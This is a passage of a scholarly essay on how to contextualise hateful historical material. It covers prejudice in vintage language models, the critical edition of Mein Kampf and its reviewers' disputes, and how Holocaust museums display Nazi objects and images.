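The *Wieszcz-XIX* models wrote their columns about Jews in response to a prompt that named the topic. The developer also tested the models with prompts from period documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model produced 2,577 continuations, of which 320 (12.42%) mentioned such a group. The developer read 32 of these in random order and judged 3 to be prejudiced.

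Three out of 32 is about 9%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. Multiplying by 12.42% gives an estimate of roughly 1.2% for the share of neutral prompts that lead to a prejudiced remark about a group, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 3%. At 1.2%, a public service that handled 10,000 such prompts a day would produce more than a hundred of these remarks.

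The estimate is rough in other ways. A search for national, ethnic and religious groups would usually miss contempt for women, and only one person judged the 32 cases. Five language models scored an earlier version of the list, and their scores differed widely.

### Who may use the models

Archivists control harmful records partly through the terms of access, and *Wieszcz-XIX* comes closest to this practice. Its developer released the models for anyone to download under a permissive licence, with a statement about their content and terms of use. The developer advises against using them in public chat without a filter and visible framing, because a member of the public may encounter an antisemitic sentence without having asked for anything of the kind, whereas a researcher who downloads a documented model knows what it is.

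The corpus has a contact for complaints. The developer permanently archived the ledger but stored the full text separately, because nobody can withdraw a single document from a permanent deposit after a valid complaint.

The other projects are less cautious about releasing models that users can converse with. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from Harvard's books. The team openly released the training data, a base model and versions that follow instructions. Levine and colleagues likewise offer talkie as a base model and a conversational model. In a two-sentence content note, they tell users that the model reflects the culture and values of its sources and can be offensive.

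Training a vintage model to hold conversations also introduces modern influence. Levine and colleagues drew their first training examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar works, but then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers. They acknowledge that this affects talkie's behaviour, and an earlier version answered in bulleted lists after this process. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by limiting the training answers almost entirely to words that appeared in the historical source. Their method may therefore preserve the prejudices of 1913 better than training with a modern judge would.

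Access matters even more for models of later periods. Luo and colleagues describe Ranke-4B, a family of models that a team of economic historians trained on text up to various dates between 1913 and 1946. That range covers all of Nazi rule.

An archive can close a file again after opening it, but a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Desai and colleagues describe a similar problem with the dataset BookCorpus, a collection of books that several developers used for training. Its creators stopped distributing it, but copies remain available elsewhere.

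### The historian's note as contamination

Vintage models need old text without later additions, and annotating the text conflicts with that need. Levine and colleagues call the entry of later material "temporal leakage" and list editorial introductions, footnotes and misdated modern documents among its causes. To reduce it, they used a classifier to detect anachronisms and filter whole documents. Some leakage remained, and talkie still learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and that Germany was later divided.

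Luo and colleagues made smaller cuts, removing ownership stamps, catalogue identifiers and notes about donors from the Harvard books. Such traces do appear in a model's output, and the researchers mention an earlier model trained on London print that produced the words "Digitized by Google". But an archivist would call a library stamp and a donor's name provenance. The researchers also removed publishers' addresses and prices from title pages, although a reader in 1913 would have seen both.

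The note proposed earlier for the *Gazette*'s column ends with the fact that the town expelled its Marrish residents two years later. That is the most important sentence in the note for most readers, but it would be an error in the training data of a model meant to contain no information from after 1932. Similarly, the developers of a German vintage model with a cutoff of 1930 could include the first edition of *Mein Kampf*, but would have to exclude the Munich edition with its 3,500 annotations.

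Some context can be added without breaking the cutoff. A note could draw on the cannery's wage records and export figures for March 1932, or a builder could add a letter that a Marrish resident wrote the same week. A ledger like the one for *Wieszcz-XIX* can record provenance outside the training text. But nothing written before the cutoff can report the expulsion, and the cutoff also excludes the Marrish woman's later memoir and the historian's chapter. The model therefore learns the accusation with little of what people later wrote against it. A historian who uses the model will know what happened in 1934, but a casual user may not, and cannot learn it from the model.

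## The case for annotation: the critical edition of Mein Kampf

The Munich edition of *Mein Kampf* is the best-known attempt to print an extremist text in full and answer it on the same page. The developer of a vintage model would have to exclude it because of its notes. Its editors had more than three years to work on it and the support of a research institute. Reviewers then examined their notes one by one, and the resulting dispute shows in unusual detail what annotation can do and how it goes wrong.

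### How historians made the edition

The Institute for Contemporary History began work on the edition in August 2012 and finished in November 2015. Four historians edited the text: Christian Hartmann, who led the project, Thomas Vordermayer, Othmar Plöckinger and Roman Töppel. *Hitler, Mein Kampf. A Critical Edition*, the institute's account of the project, puts the core team at five historians during the busiest phase. Because Hitler had opinions on nearly everything, the team also consulted specialists in fields such as human genetics, Japanese studies, Jewish studies and economic history. Bavaria promised the project half a million euros, then withdrew the money. The institute carried on with other funds and published the two volumes itself on 8 January 2016.

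The critical edition weighs 5.2 kilograms. Its catalogue entry in the Institute for Contemporary History's *Individual Publications* lists 1,966 pages, though press reports usually give 1,948. The institute advertises more than 3,500 notes, but Hartmann, in a German text for the institute, counts over 3,700 across the book's 27 chapters.

Only 23 pages of typescript and drafts survive, so the editors printed the first edition of each volume and recorded how seven selected printings differed. Most of the differences are tiny. The historian Götz Aly, whose review appears in the collection edited by Gestrich and Schaich, mocks the editors for noting that a printer in 1939 replaced one German verb meaning "grow fond of" with another and that the original verb returned in 1944. But this tedious comparison did establish that Hitler changed almost nothing of substance in his book over twenty years.

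### The page

Hitler's text is printed on the right-hand page with its original page breaks, and the variants are in the margin beside it. The explanatory notes fill the left-hand page and continue below Hitler's text. The editors call this "encirclement". In *Hitler, Mein Kampf*, the institute's director, Wirsching (2017), promised that nobody could read a single page without being aware of the commentary.

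Schieder (2017), a historian of the period, disputes this in the review *Hitler's Mein Kampf*. Schieder counted at least fifty left-hand pages with three notes or fewer and at least ten with none. Since Hitler's text keeps its old page breaks and sits in its own block, an admirer can read the right-hand pages straight through as if they were an old printing. Schieder would have broken up the original layout and marked the old page numbers in the text, as many scholarly editors do.

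A corpus builder who wanted to use such an edition would also have to decide where to put the notes. A model processes text as a single sequence of tokens, so the notes can't sit beside the passages they correct. Each note could come before the sentence it corrects, straight after it, or in a block at the end of the page, by which point Hitler may be discussing another subject.

### Correcting, tracing and following up

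Some notes correct facts. Hitler writes that he moved from Vienna to Munich in 1912. The editors give the correct year, 1913, and a motive for the false date: Hitler stayed in Vienna until after his twenty-fourth birthday that April, when he could collect his father's inheritance. The false date supports his larger story of five years of hunger in Vienna, during which he says he lived on what he earned as a labourer and minor painter. According to Wirsching, he had an orphan's allowance and money from his mother's estate, and could have lived without regular work. Hardly any reader could work this out from the book alone.

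Corrections can be disputed too. The editors doubt Hitler's claim that he once worked on a Viennese building site. Schieder thinks the claim is true, because Hitler repeated it years later when comparing himself with Mussolini. That is weak evidence, since Hitler would have had good reason to keep telling this story of a humble past even if he had invented it.

An especially large number of the notes trace Hitler's ideas to earlier writers. Where he denies that Jews have contributed anything to art, for example, the editors name the composer Richard Wagner as a source. They want to strip Hitler of his aura by showing how little in the book was original. But they can seldom prove that he had read a particular work, and Schieder complains that they often settle for calling a passage "reminiscent" of one. In one place they connect Hitler's blood metaphors with a fourth-century Syrian religious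 teacher. Schieder remarks that reading everything the notes suggest would have taken up all of Hitler's time.

Wirsching partly answers this by arguing that the notes also show these ideas were common among *völkisch* (ethnic-nationalist) writers long before Hitler adopted them, and that National Socialism therefore grew out of German political culture rather than coming from outside it. Which pamphlet Hitler read hardly matters for that argument, though it does matter if the editors want to call him a plagiarist.

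Other notes describe later events, which scholarly editors rarely do. When Hitler demands that the state prevent people he calls defective from having children, the editors connect this with the sterilisation law that his government passed in 1933. In the book's most notorious passage, he writes that Germany's losses in the First World War would not have been in vain if twelve or fifteen thousand Jews had suffered poison gas as German soldiers did. Wolfgang Benz, a historian of antisemitism whose review Gestrich and Schaich reprint, had to try several index entries before he found the passage, but thought the note on it was worth the search.

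The editors first set the passage beside other violent anti-Jewish rhetoric and describe how Heinrich Himmler, later head of the SS, responded to it. They then explain that no plan for extermination existed in the mid-1920s. Nazi policy after 1933 aimed at first to exclude and expel Jews. The intention to murder them developed step by step after Germany occupied Poland, and hardened when Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The editors also give the stages of the murder and the number of victims. The note therefore guards against both dismissing the sentence as bluster and reading it as a finished plan.

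The short note suggested earlier for the *Harbour Gazette* column already does two of these jobs, by giving the wages Marrish workers earned and reporting the expulsion. An editor following the Munich edition would also look for the columnist's sources. If three other newspapers had run the same complaint that winter about a different minority, the editor could add this to the note, and readers would learn that the columnist had not observed anything in Dock Street.

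### Why the editors thought it necessary

The editors' first argument is that people will read *Mein Kampf* regardless of what scholars do, because Bavaria's ban on new printings never took the text out of circulation. The Institute for Contemporary History therefore offers its edition as a "counter-text" to the versions without commentary. Neil Gregor, a historian of modern Germany, points out a legal advantage in an essay for Gestrich and Schaich's collection. A far-right publisher in Germany might claim to be reprinting the book only for study, but that claim is much harder to believe once a scholarly edition is on sale.

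Wirsching also rejects the idea that sensible readers can see through Hitler unaided. In January 1914 Hitler wrote to the authorities in Linz about his miserable youth, and Wirsching finds four of the letter's six statements demonstrably false. Hitler told much the same story in *Mein Kampf* ten years later. A reader who dislikes his tone may still believe that he went hungry. Wirsching also argues that treating the book as taboo makes it look more powerful than it is, as though Hitler still had a demonic hold on people.

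The first argument changes when applied to a language model. Someone who chooses the Munich volumes will probably not also read an unannotated copy, so the two versions compete. But a model trained on a web crawl is trained on the unannotated copies along with the annotated one, unless the developer has found and deleted them.

### Honour and the survivors

Ian Kershaw, Hitler's biographer, immediately answered Adler's objection that a scholarly edition dignifies its text. He pointed out at the launch that scholars routinely edit the works of dictators, including Stalin and Mussolini, and that the Munich institute had already published Hitler's speeches. In the essay *An Unnecessary Undertaking?*, the German journalist and historian Bahners (2017) calls the comparison hasty, arguing that no other tyrant's manifesto has been both typeset like a classic and contradicted line by line.

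The page layout was an avoidable mistake. The editors openly cite older printings of the Hebrew Bible and the Talmud, the central work of Jewish law, as precedents for surrounding the text with commentary. Several reviewers, including Schieder, found this tasteless in an edition of Hitler. Bahners adds that the editors rejected one typeface because its designer had run a Nazi-era printing school, yet saw no problem with following the layout of the Talmud.

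Gert Ueding, a scholar of rhetoric who also appears in Gestrich and Schaich's volume, replies to Adler differently. He argues that calling the book absolute evil lifts it out of history, which is roughly what Hitler wanted, though he wanted it exalted rather than condemned. This is persuasive as an argument about understanding the book, but it does little for someone who is hurt to see it in a shop window.

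Charlotte Knobloch, who leads Munich's Jewish community, opposed the edition after consulting other survivors, and compared it to a Pandora's box that nobody could close again. The Central Council of Jews in Germany welcomed it as a teaching tool, while the World Jewish Congress voiced concern. Wirsching accepts that some survivors may never be reconciled to a reprint and that others must respect their indignation. But he denies that scholarship and sympathy are opposed, and thinks that explaining the crimes helps preserve the victims' dignity.

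Bahners finds this attitude condescending, especially where the editors call Knobloch's judgement psychologically comprehensible, as if it were a symptom instead of an argument. The institute's past makes the charge more serious. In 1958 it published the prison notes of Rudolf Höß, the commandant of Auschwitz. In 1965 it rejected H. G. Adler's manuscript on the deportation of the Jews, although it had funded his research. Adler was a survivor of Auschwitz and the father of Jeremy Adler. The institute's referees called the manuscript highly personal and objected that the author had been directly involved.

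None of this makes the 2016 notes wrong, but it shows how a standard of detachment can determine who gets to write the notes. The referees' rule would let a historian from the capital annotate the *Gazette*'s column but exclude the daughter of an expelled Marrish family, who might be the only person alive who knows what "idle" meant in Dock Street.

### Who needs it

In his foreword, Wirsching calls it undisputed that releasing the book without a standard critical edition would be irresponsible. Bahners replies that people disputed exactly this for years. He also points out that the editors present the book as too dangerous to be published without commentary, yet in answering Knobloch they call it old, stale and in many respects incomprehensible to readers today.

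Benz thought the edition superfluous before it appeared and still had doubts afterwards, despite the praise for its scholarship. He argued that specialists had long had access to the text, and that general readers could learn nearly as much, more comfortably, from a biography. He did not expect the radical right to buy it either, because *Mein Kampf* plays only a minor part in their world today. Wolfram Pyta, another contributor to Gestrich and Schaich's collection, gives the best answer. He points to notes on the early Nazi Party that draw on archival material few scholars had used. These notes are new research, and no biography would have room for all of them.

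Schieder attributes the edition's faults to its attempt to serve two audiences. The general public needs plenty of explanation and very little textual apparatus, while specialists already know the history and need the variants but hardly any explanation. Schieder concedes that trying to serve both was probably the only solution, but it made the volumes too unwieldy for most lay readers and too full of familiar facts for experts.

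Aly complains that the editors explain the wrong things in their notes. When Hitler mentions that few Jews lived in Linz during his school days there, the editors supply a figure of 587 at most, with three references. "Why the lesson?" Aly asks, since Hitler was right on this point. The editors pass over Hitler's promise that workers would rise to equality with the classes above them, which Aly considers crucial to the party's success. The edition shows readers at length that Hitler lied, but explains much less about why millions of Germans liked what they heard.

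A note on the *Gazette* could go wrong in the same way. It might correct the columnist's wage figures without explaining why anyone in town believed him. Two hundred families had just lost their income, and the column gave them someone to blame. If the annotator leaves that out, readers will reject the column more easily but struggle to understand its appeal.

### Notes that backfire

*On the Advantage and Disadvantage of the 2016 Model of ‘Mein Kampf’* (Zimmermann, 2017), a review by an Israeli historian of Germany, opens with a story from the 1890s. Somebody gave the young politician Helmut von Gerlach a pamphlet from an association that fought antisemitism, and after reading it he concluded that the antisemites were right. Zimmermann fears that the notes in the Munich edition could have a similar effect.

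Most of the examples come from "Nation and Race", the chapter in which Hitler sets out his racial theory. The editors trace the slur about art to Wagner, then mention two Jewish composers who agreed with him. Where Hitler claims that Jews only pretend to be a religious community and are really a people, the editors note that Zionists also considered Jews a people. In another note they discuss whether Jews smelled of garlic and cite a passage in the Talmud that recommends eating it. Zimmermann does not dispute the accuracy of many of these details, but their cumulative effect may be to make a reader who knows little Jewish history think that Jews themselves had admitted Hitler's claims were true.

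The editors also leave some accusations unannotated, including the claim that Jews brought Black people into the Rhineland. Zimmermann argues that because the editors set out to answer the text point by point, they seem to agree with any claim they don't answer. Adler made a similar complaint a year after publication. He listed dozens of slanders that the editors had either left without comment or only documented with further slanders from the same period, and he wanted the edition withdrawn.

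Alan Steinweis, a Holocaust scholar who sits on the institute's advisory board and had written a memorandum for the project, answered Adler in Gestrich and Schaich's collection. He argues that the editors rebut a great many of Hitler's factual claims, but that no footnote can disprove expressions of hatred, such as calling Jews the devil's people. He trusts readers of two such formidable volumes to recognise bigotry without help, and accuses Adler of picking out isolated passages while ignoring the editors' plain hostility to antisemitism.

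This deals fairly well with the missing notes, but not with the garlic example. Zimmermann's worst examples are notes that the editors did write and that put accurate facts beside a false accusation. The *Gazette*'s annotator could easily do the same. Suppose a Marrish trade unionist had complained in 1931 that a few families were accepting low wages. A note citing that complaint would be true, relevant and well sourced, but directly under the column it would look like a confession.

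Experiments on corrections support only part of this fear. Corrections generally reduce belief in a false claim without removing all of its influence, and they rarely strengthen the belief. The results for general content warnings are less encouraging. These warnings tend to make people uneasy beforehand and do little to change how they respond to the material or how well they understand it. However, most participants read something short, and few experiments resemble reading a five-kilogram edition of Mein Kampf. The evidence from Gerlach's conversion is also limited, because it rests on one man's recollection.

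If the pattern holds for historical texts, a note giving the wage at the cannery should do more good than a banner saying that old newspapers may offend. Zimmermann would prefer to replace most of the individual rebuttals with a brief essay before each chapter. The Munich edition already has chapter introductions, so this would mean moving the argument into them and cutting many of the notes. Zimmermann also recommends a shorter kind of book, modelled on *What Hitler Wants* (1939), in which the British linguist Emily Lorimer summarised and answered *Mein Kampf* in 180 pages. But this would abandon annotation and replace the source with scholarship, as Adler prefers.

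### Whether a frame can decontaminate the book

The historian Maiken Umbach reviewed the edition for *History Today*, in a piece that Gestrich and Schaich reprint, and asked whether scholarship can decontaminate *Mein Kampf*. She thinks that people who treat the debate as one about preventing hate speech have misunderstood the book. Anyone looking for material to stir up a crowd would do better with Joseph Goebbels's speeches or the caricatures in the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. *Mein Kampf* is long-winded and personal, and it keeps its symbolic power because readers expect it to explain Hitler.

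Umbach argues that the notes weaken the book's power by showing how ordinary much of it was. Hitler borrowed from respectable conservatives, and occasionally from liberals and socialists, and these familiar ideas helped his wilder conclusions pass as common sense. The notes let readers see how superficially respectable talk of national greatness turned into a programme of murder. Umbach is therefore broadly in favour of the edition, though what she describes is closer to explaining the book's harmful ideas than to removing them, since they remain in the text and readers better understand where they came from.

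Gregor points to a difficulty throughout the edition: the editors had to show how the text works while preventing it from persuading readers. Explaining why a sentence appealed to Germans in 1925 requires taking that appeal seriously, which conflicts with the aim of neutralising it. Gregor still thinks the institute was right to publish, but after the nationalist election victories of 2016, the edition's thousands of footnotes seemed to him less a confident civics lesson than a fragile defence.

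### What happened after publication

The institute printed only 4,000 copies at first. According to DW's *Limited edition of 'Mein Kampf' drives up prices online* (2016), it did not want to risk the embarrassment of putting Hitler on the bestseller lists with a large first run. The edition had 15,000 advance orders by publication day and reached number one on *Der Spiegel*'s list that April. Mund (2017), in *Critical edition of "Mein Kampf" set for sixth printing*, reports that 85,000 copies sold within a year.

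According to DW's *Hitler's 'Mein Kampf' becomes best-seller in Germany* (2017), the publisher said its data showed that the buyers were teachers and people interested in history, not right-wing radicals. Zimmermann suspects that many were curious about what Germans call the "poison cabinet" of forbidden books. Both may be right, but neither claim shows what the buyers thought after reading the book, or whether they read much of it.

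Mund also quotes the institute's statement that nobody had filed a criminal complaint against the edition, that the far right had not used it in a propaganda campaign, and that right-wing publishers had not tried to cause disruption with a rival *Mein Kampf* immediately after the copyright expired. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but it is poor evidence that the notes work, because Benz had expected the far right to ignore the edition anyway. Testing the notes would require giving the same chapter to two similar groups of readers, one with the notes and one without, and comparing what each group believed afterwards.

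Bavaria's centre for civic education began preparing a handbook on using extracts in schools. Wirsching had mixed feelings about this and warned against putting Hitler at the centre of history lessons. Since July 2022 the institute has also offered the entire edition online, free and searchable. This makes the institute's argument about competition much stronger, because a pupil who types the title into a search engine can now find the annotated text for free, just like the unannotated one. Readers can also search the edition instead of struggling with the index as Benz did.

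In 2021 the Paris publisher Fayard brought out a French edition titled *Historiciser le mal* ("Historicising Evil"), without Hitler's name on the cover. The Munich volumes have his name in brown on grey linen, which Adler took for the colours of the Nazi Party and the German army. Steinweis, who had attended a design meeting in 2014, thought this reading was paranoid and asked whether blue was forbidden too, since the air force had worn it.

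Adler had compared the two projects while the French one was still a plan, and he cared more about who was in charge than about covers. In France, an independent publisher vouched for the book, a translator who had translated Holocaust testimony was working on it, and an international academic board was supervising. In Munich, the institute employed most of the staff, supervised them through its own advisory board and published the result itself. Adler did not want an edition in either country, but his comparison suggests that anyone who annotates such material should have the notes checked by outsiders who are free to object.

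### What the method demands of an annotator

The Munich team knew as much about National Socialism as any group of its size, but Zimmermann found that they misunderstood both Orthodox and Liberal Judaism in Germany, missed standard works on antisemitism, and misspelled his name when listing one of his own German books. The team had consulted experts in Jewish studies, and Zimmermann supposes that either those experts knew too little or nobody showed them the final text. An annotator needs to know the people under attack as well as the attacker, and for a provincial newspaper's remarks about a small minority, there may be nobody with that knowledge to ask.

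The notes also have to be specific, and somebody has to choose which true details to include. The figure of 587 Jews in Linz and the passage on garlic are precise, but the note on poison gas is better because the editors worked out how a reader might misunderstand the sentence and chose their facts accordingly. To write an equally good note on the *Gazette*, somebody would have to find the cannery's payroll, then decide to include the wage and leave out the trade unionist's complaint, or include the complaint only with an explanation.

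Annotation like this takes space and time. "Nation and Race" fills 33 pages in the original and 83 in the Munich edition, and the suggested note on the *Gazette*'s column is a little longer than the column itself. The Munich team needed forty months for two volumes. If only one in a hundred of Harvard's digitised books called for the same treatment, a single team working at that speed would need more than 16,000 years.

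## The case for context through arrangement: Holocaust museums

A museum curator can change how people see an object without writing much about it. The curator decides whether to show it, how large and brightly lit it is, what visitors see before it and what stands next to it. If a town museum hung the *Harbour Gazette*'s column beside the cannery's wage book and a suitcase that belonged to an expelled Marrish family, visitors would understand most of what the annotator needed a paragraph to explain.

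This approach could appeal to corpus builders, who cannot write a Munich-style commentary for each of a million books but do choose which documents to include and in what amounts.

### A booklet near a poster

In January 2009 the US Holocaust Memorial Museum in Washington opened "State of Deception", an exhibition on Nazi propaganda. Its curator, Steven Luckert, told the design magazine Print (*State of Deception*) that nearly 1.3 million people had visited by the end of 2011, more than had visited any of the museum's earlier special exhibitions.

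The curators had to explain the propaganda's appeal without reviving it, the same difficulty Gregor saw in the Munich edition. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum explains that the Nazis needed to win over much of the population, not only fanatics, and that it wanted visitors to see the "insidious allure" of their methods. Luckert stresses that Hitler borrowed those methods from Allied propaganda in the First World War, rival socialist and communist parties, the Italian Fascists and commercial advertising. Showing these borrowings makes Hitler look less like a genius, as the Munich edition's notes on his sources do.

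The museum did not play down the material. *Nazis' 'Terrible Weapon,' Aimed at Minds and Hearts*, a review in History News Network, describes a dark corridor that visitors entered after introductory videos. At the end was a 1932 campaign poster showing Hitler's face, half in light and half in shadow, above the single word "Hitler".

Elsewhere in the exhibition, a JTA reporter noticed *Der Anti-Nazi*, a small booklet that a German Jewish umbrella group published the same year to refute Nazi claims. Luckert thought its arguments were unassailable but had no impact. The booklet lay near a huge poster of Hitler, so visitors could see how unequal the contest had been.

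*Der Anti-Nazi* rebutted Nazi claims, roughly as the Munich editors do in their notes, at a time when doing so could still have made a difference. Its failure suggests that a correct rebuttal achieves little if hardly anyone reads it. It does not prove that rebuttals are useless, because the Nazi party could reach far more people than the booklet's publishers could.

The museum surrounded the originals with a great deal of modern material. *United States Holocaust Memorial Museum*, a page by Cortina Productions, which made this material, lists nine films, five interactive displays and a soundscape. A travelling version later went to the United Nations, where it opened with Hitler's 1924 remark that propaganda is a terrible weapon in the hands of an expert. The Forward's critic, in *Why Nazi Propaganda Is Not As Relevant As You Might Think*, found this version of limited use for understanding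 the present. The opening quotation also seems a doubtful choice, because it lets Hitler introduce the subject and implies that he is the expert.

### Fourteen exhibits on work tables

The House of Austrian History, a national museum in Vienna, receives offers of Nazi objects every week, mostly from people who found them in a cellar or attic. Some leave them at the ticket desk without explanation. From December 2021 to January 2023, the museum ran "Hitler entsorgen" ("Disposing of Hitler"), an exhibition about what to do with such objects.

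The curators describe their choices in detail in *Aura versus Dialogue* (Beckershaus, Benedik and colleagues, 2023). The title refers to the philosopher Walter Benjamin's idea of "aura", the special presence that an original object seems to have. Most museums want visitors to feel it, but the curators worried that a Nazi object's aura could encourage people to admire the object.

The exhibition's organisers selected 14 objects or groups of objects from the collection. Apart from two bronze heads of Hitler, they avoided anything sensational and preferred things that looked harmless, such as charity badges with childish pictures. One exhibit was a piece of furniture that came from a Nazi organisation's lodgings and was reworked by a Jewish family after they returned from exile.

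The curators laid the objects on the floor of glass cases built like wooden tables, without spotlights or pedestals, as if a colleague had just put them down for inspection. They chose a patterned office carpet and modern colours over the greys that people associate with archives and Nazi propaganda. They also displayed the packaging the objects had arrived in. One donor had put badges inherited from her grandfather in a light-bulb box and written "Nazi filth" on it, so visitors could see what the innocent-looking badges were without a label from the curators.

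The team discussed at length how to display a soldier's dress bayonet. They feared that a dramatic display would make the weapon more attractive, and that placing it casually on a desk would almost invite visitors to pick it up. They finally laid it nearly parallel to the edge of the case with the handle on the left, so that it was symbolically out of reach for right-handed people, though probably few visitors noticed.

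The choice of photo albums had a clearer drawback. The curators wanted to show how soldiers remembered the war, and chose three albums that an Austrian veteran had put together between 1957 and 1962. They passed over albums with graphic violence because they did not want to humiliate the victims again. But the veteran had left out the violence too and presented the war as an adventure, so visitors depended on the exhibition text to learn what was missing. A corpus builder who includes only the milder propaganda has the same problem, because the model is then trained on material that makes the movement look milder than it was.

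The team also discussed whether letting daylight fade the objects might be better than protecting them. They decided against it because the damage would destroy evidence that later generations might need. Beckershaus and colleagues changed almost everything around the objects but followed the archivists' rule of leaving the originals intact.

### Keep, sell or destroy?

According to DW, visitors received a card with their ticket and had to decide whether to keep, sell or destroy the object on it. The ten different cards each had a drawing, an invented story of how someone had found the object, and its black-market price. Visitors could add a reason for their choice and put their card on a public board. The curators chose drawings over photographs partly because an illustrator could disrupt the Nazi style without making the object look harmless.

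Burtscher (2025), who had worked as an educator at the museum, counted the answers in a master's thesis, *Müll oder Museum?* Visitors left 9,037 completed cards, about 23% of the 40,000 the museum had printed. The table gives the results overall and for four of the ten objects. The remaining cards had no clear answer.

| Object | Keep | Destroy | Sell |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All ten objects | 69.7% | 16.5% | 9.8% |
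| Membership card of the League of German Girls | 80.5% | 10.4% | 5.1% |
| *Mein Kampf* | 66.2% | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| SS dagger | 65.1% | 16.8% | 13.7% |
| Plate with a Nazi eagle stamped on the back | 60.9% | 25.6% | 9.0% |

Visitors were more willing to destroy a dinner plate than an SS dagger. Burtscher suggests that the thought of eating from the plate disgusted them, but also that they may have seen it as worthless and easy to smash. Either way, their discomfort did not reliably reflect how closely an object was connected with violence. People who rate texts for a toxicity filter might likewise react more strongly to a crude joke than to a polite article in favour of sterilisation.

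Among the visitors who gave reasons, 27.4% of those writing in German wanted to destroy *Mein Kampf*, compared with 12.9% of those writing in other languages. One visitor wanted to burn it because most libraries already had a copy and its ideas should not spread unchecked in private homes. Another wanted to keep it on a shelf beside books about Auschwitz and biographies of survivors, so that the surrounding books would provide the case against it.

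The figures do not show what people would do with a real object. Burtscher points out that the visitors who took part may have cared more about the subject than other visitors, and that they answered publicly in a museum, where keeping things probably seemed the proper answer. Destruction was the choice on 25.7% of cards without a reason and 15.6% of cards with one. Writing a reason may have made people reconsider, or people who wanted to destroy something may have felt less need to explain themselves.

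### What visitors take away

Both museums hoped to influence their visitors. The House of Austrian History's web page *Disposing of Hitler* asks how Nazi relics can strengthen democratic awareness today. When "State of Deception" travelled to Brussels, the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum encouraged visitors to consider how they would combat hatred and antisemitism. But no study seems to have measured visitors' knowledge or attitudes before and after either exhibition. Attendance figures show that people wanted to see "State of Deception", and the Vienna cards record opinions at a single moment, so neither can show whether anyone changed their mind.

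There is better evidence that a display can go wrong. Blumenthal (2024) reports in *One Hope From Changes at This Holocaust Museum* that security cameras at the Zekelman Holocaust Center near Detroit caught some visitors giving the Nazi salute to a portrait of Hitler about six metres high. Pupils also took selfies in front of a black uniform from the Nazi security service.

In a $31 million redesign, the museum removed the portrait and rearranged a pile of Nazi banners to hide the swastikas. It kept the uniform but partly blocked the view of it with photographs of German soldiers relaxing or leading Jews to be shot. "When you look at the uniform, you are also forced to see the photos," the chief executive said. The museum also gave more space to survivors. CAJM's *Holocaust Museums at a Crossroads* notes that nearly every display now carries a quotation from a survivor who lived in Michigan.

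The salutes show that some visitors used a condemned man's portrait to honour him, or at least to play at it, in a building devoted to his victims. But nobody published a count, and removing the portrait would have stopped people saluting it whatever replaced it. The effect of the photographs in front of the uniform is unknown. The museum's curator, Mark Mulder, still allows selfies because he expects visitors to remember more if they have some freedom. He bases this on educational theory, not on results from the museum. A proper test there would be valuable, since about 35,000 of its 60,000 annual visitors are students, mostly aged 13 or 14.

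### The dispute over perpetrators' photographs

The Zekelman museum's solution relies on photographs of the crimes, which some historians would rather not display. In *Choosing Not to Look* (2008), the historian Susan Crane questions whether museums should show Holocaust atrocity photographs at all, and argues that they are not the best way to teach people about the horrors. According to Blumenthal, she proposed returning the pictures to their countries of origin to stop them becoming "atrocious objects of banal attention".

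One objection to showing perpetrators' photographs concerns the people in them. In December 1941, German units and local collaborators shot 2,750 Jews on a beach at Šķēde in Latvia. An SS officer, probably Carl-Emil Strott, photographed them before they died. In one picture a ten-year-old girl, Sorella Epstein, hides her face from him. Hébert, in *‘Not to Tiptoe Away in the Face of Suffering’*, observes that anyone who looks at the photograph takes up the photographer's position, so Sorella now hides her face from us. Hébert still believes that looking can be justified.

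Enlarging the pictures makes this worse. Until 2025 the Mémorial de Caen, a war museum in France, displayed life-sized pictures of camps and mass executions in darkened rooms. James Bulgin, who runs the Holocaust galleries at London's Imperial War Museum, says in the International Business Times article *Museums Rethink How The Holocaust Should Be Shown* that older displays of this kind denied the people in the images any agency, respect or identity.

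Repeated viewing may also dull people's reactions. Högner and Schmidt (2025), in *Depicting Atrocities*, describe a project that collected about 70 hours of film of liberated camps and of German atrocities. Researchers were supposed to avoid very violent images in talks and never crop them or use them as slide backgrounds, but they still became used to showing corpses. Shortly before the final conference, Högner and Schmidt circulated a draft about this, and a notable number of speakers cut some of these images from their presentations. Högner and Schmidt conclude that speakers had often included the images out of habit. Some may simply have been considerate towards colleagues who had raised the issue, but they evidently did not think they needed every picture.

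Paul Morrow, a scholar of mass atrocity, defends looking at Holocaust images in The Conversation's *Is it ethical to show Holocaust images?*. Prosecutors used perpetrators' own photographs, including the famous picture of a boy with raised hands in the Warsaw ghetto, to convict them. Even a perpetrator's photograph shows a recognisable human being, whereas Nazi cartoonists drew Jews with claws and fangs. Morrow wants museums to tell visitors exactly what they are seeing. He also cites the historian Omer Bartov, who worried about the footage of victims in the Washington museum's main exhibition but thought its pictures of Jewish life before the war made it better than other displays. Those pictures let visitors meet people before seeing what the Nazis did to them.

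Crane herself allowed exceptions. *The Special Case of Four Auschwitz Photographs* (Crane, 2008), another article from the same year, reviews a book by the art historian Georges Didi-Huberman about pictures that Jewish prisoners secretly took in 1944. The SS had forced these prisoners to remove and burn the bodies of people murdered in the gas chambers. The prisoners smuggled the film out in a toothpaste tube. Didi-Huberman argues that people must look at the four photographs, and look at them together. Publishers often cropped the black edges to bring out the figures, but the edges show that the photographer was hiding inside a crematorium building. Crane found Didi-Huberman's approach productive, and it is a good argument against trimming a document to the part that seems useful.

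Only some of this applies to written propaganda. The *Gazette*'s column doesn't show anyone's face, though a perpetrator's report on a massacre may name or describe the victims. Hébert's point about taking the photographer's position applies more directly, because a model in pretraining is trained to continue the column as its author would.

### Films that require a discussion

Germany has a stricter arrangement for some Nazi films. *Unter Vorbehalt* (2012), a programme from the Zeughauskino, the German Historical Museum's cinema in Berlin, explains that cinemas may show these "reserved films" only with an introduction and an audience discussion. The screening must help people understand National Socialism. The list then had more than 40 feature-length films, including the antisemitic drama *Jud Süß*. The programme's organisers complained that people constantly discussed a few notorious titles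 that hardly anyone had seen, while most of the others were completely unknown.

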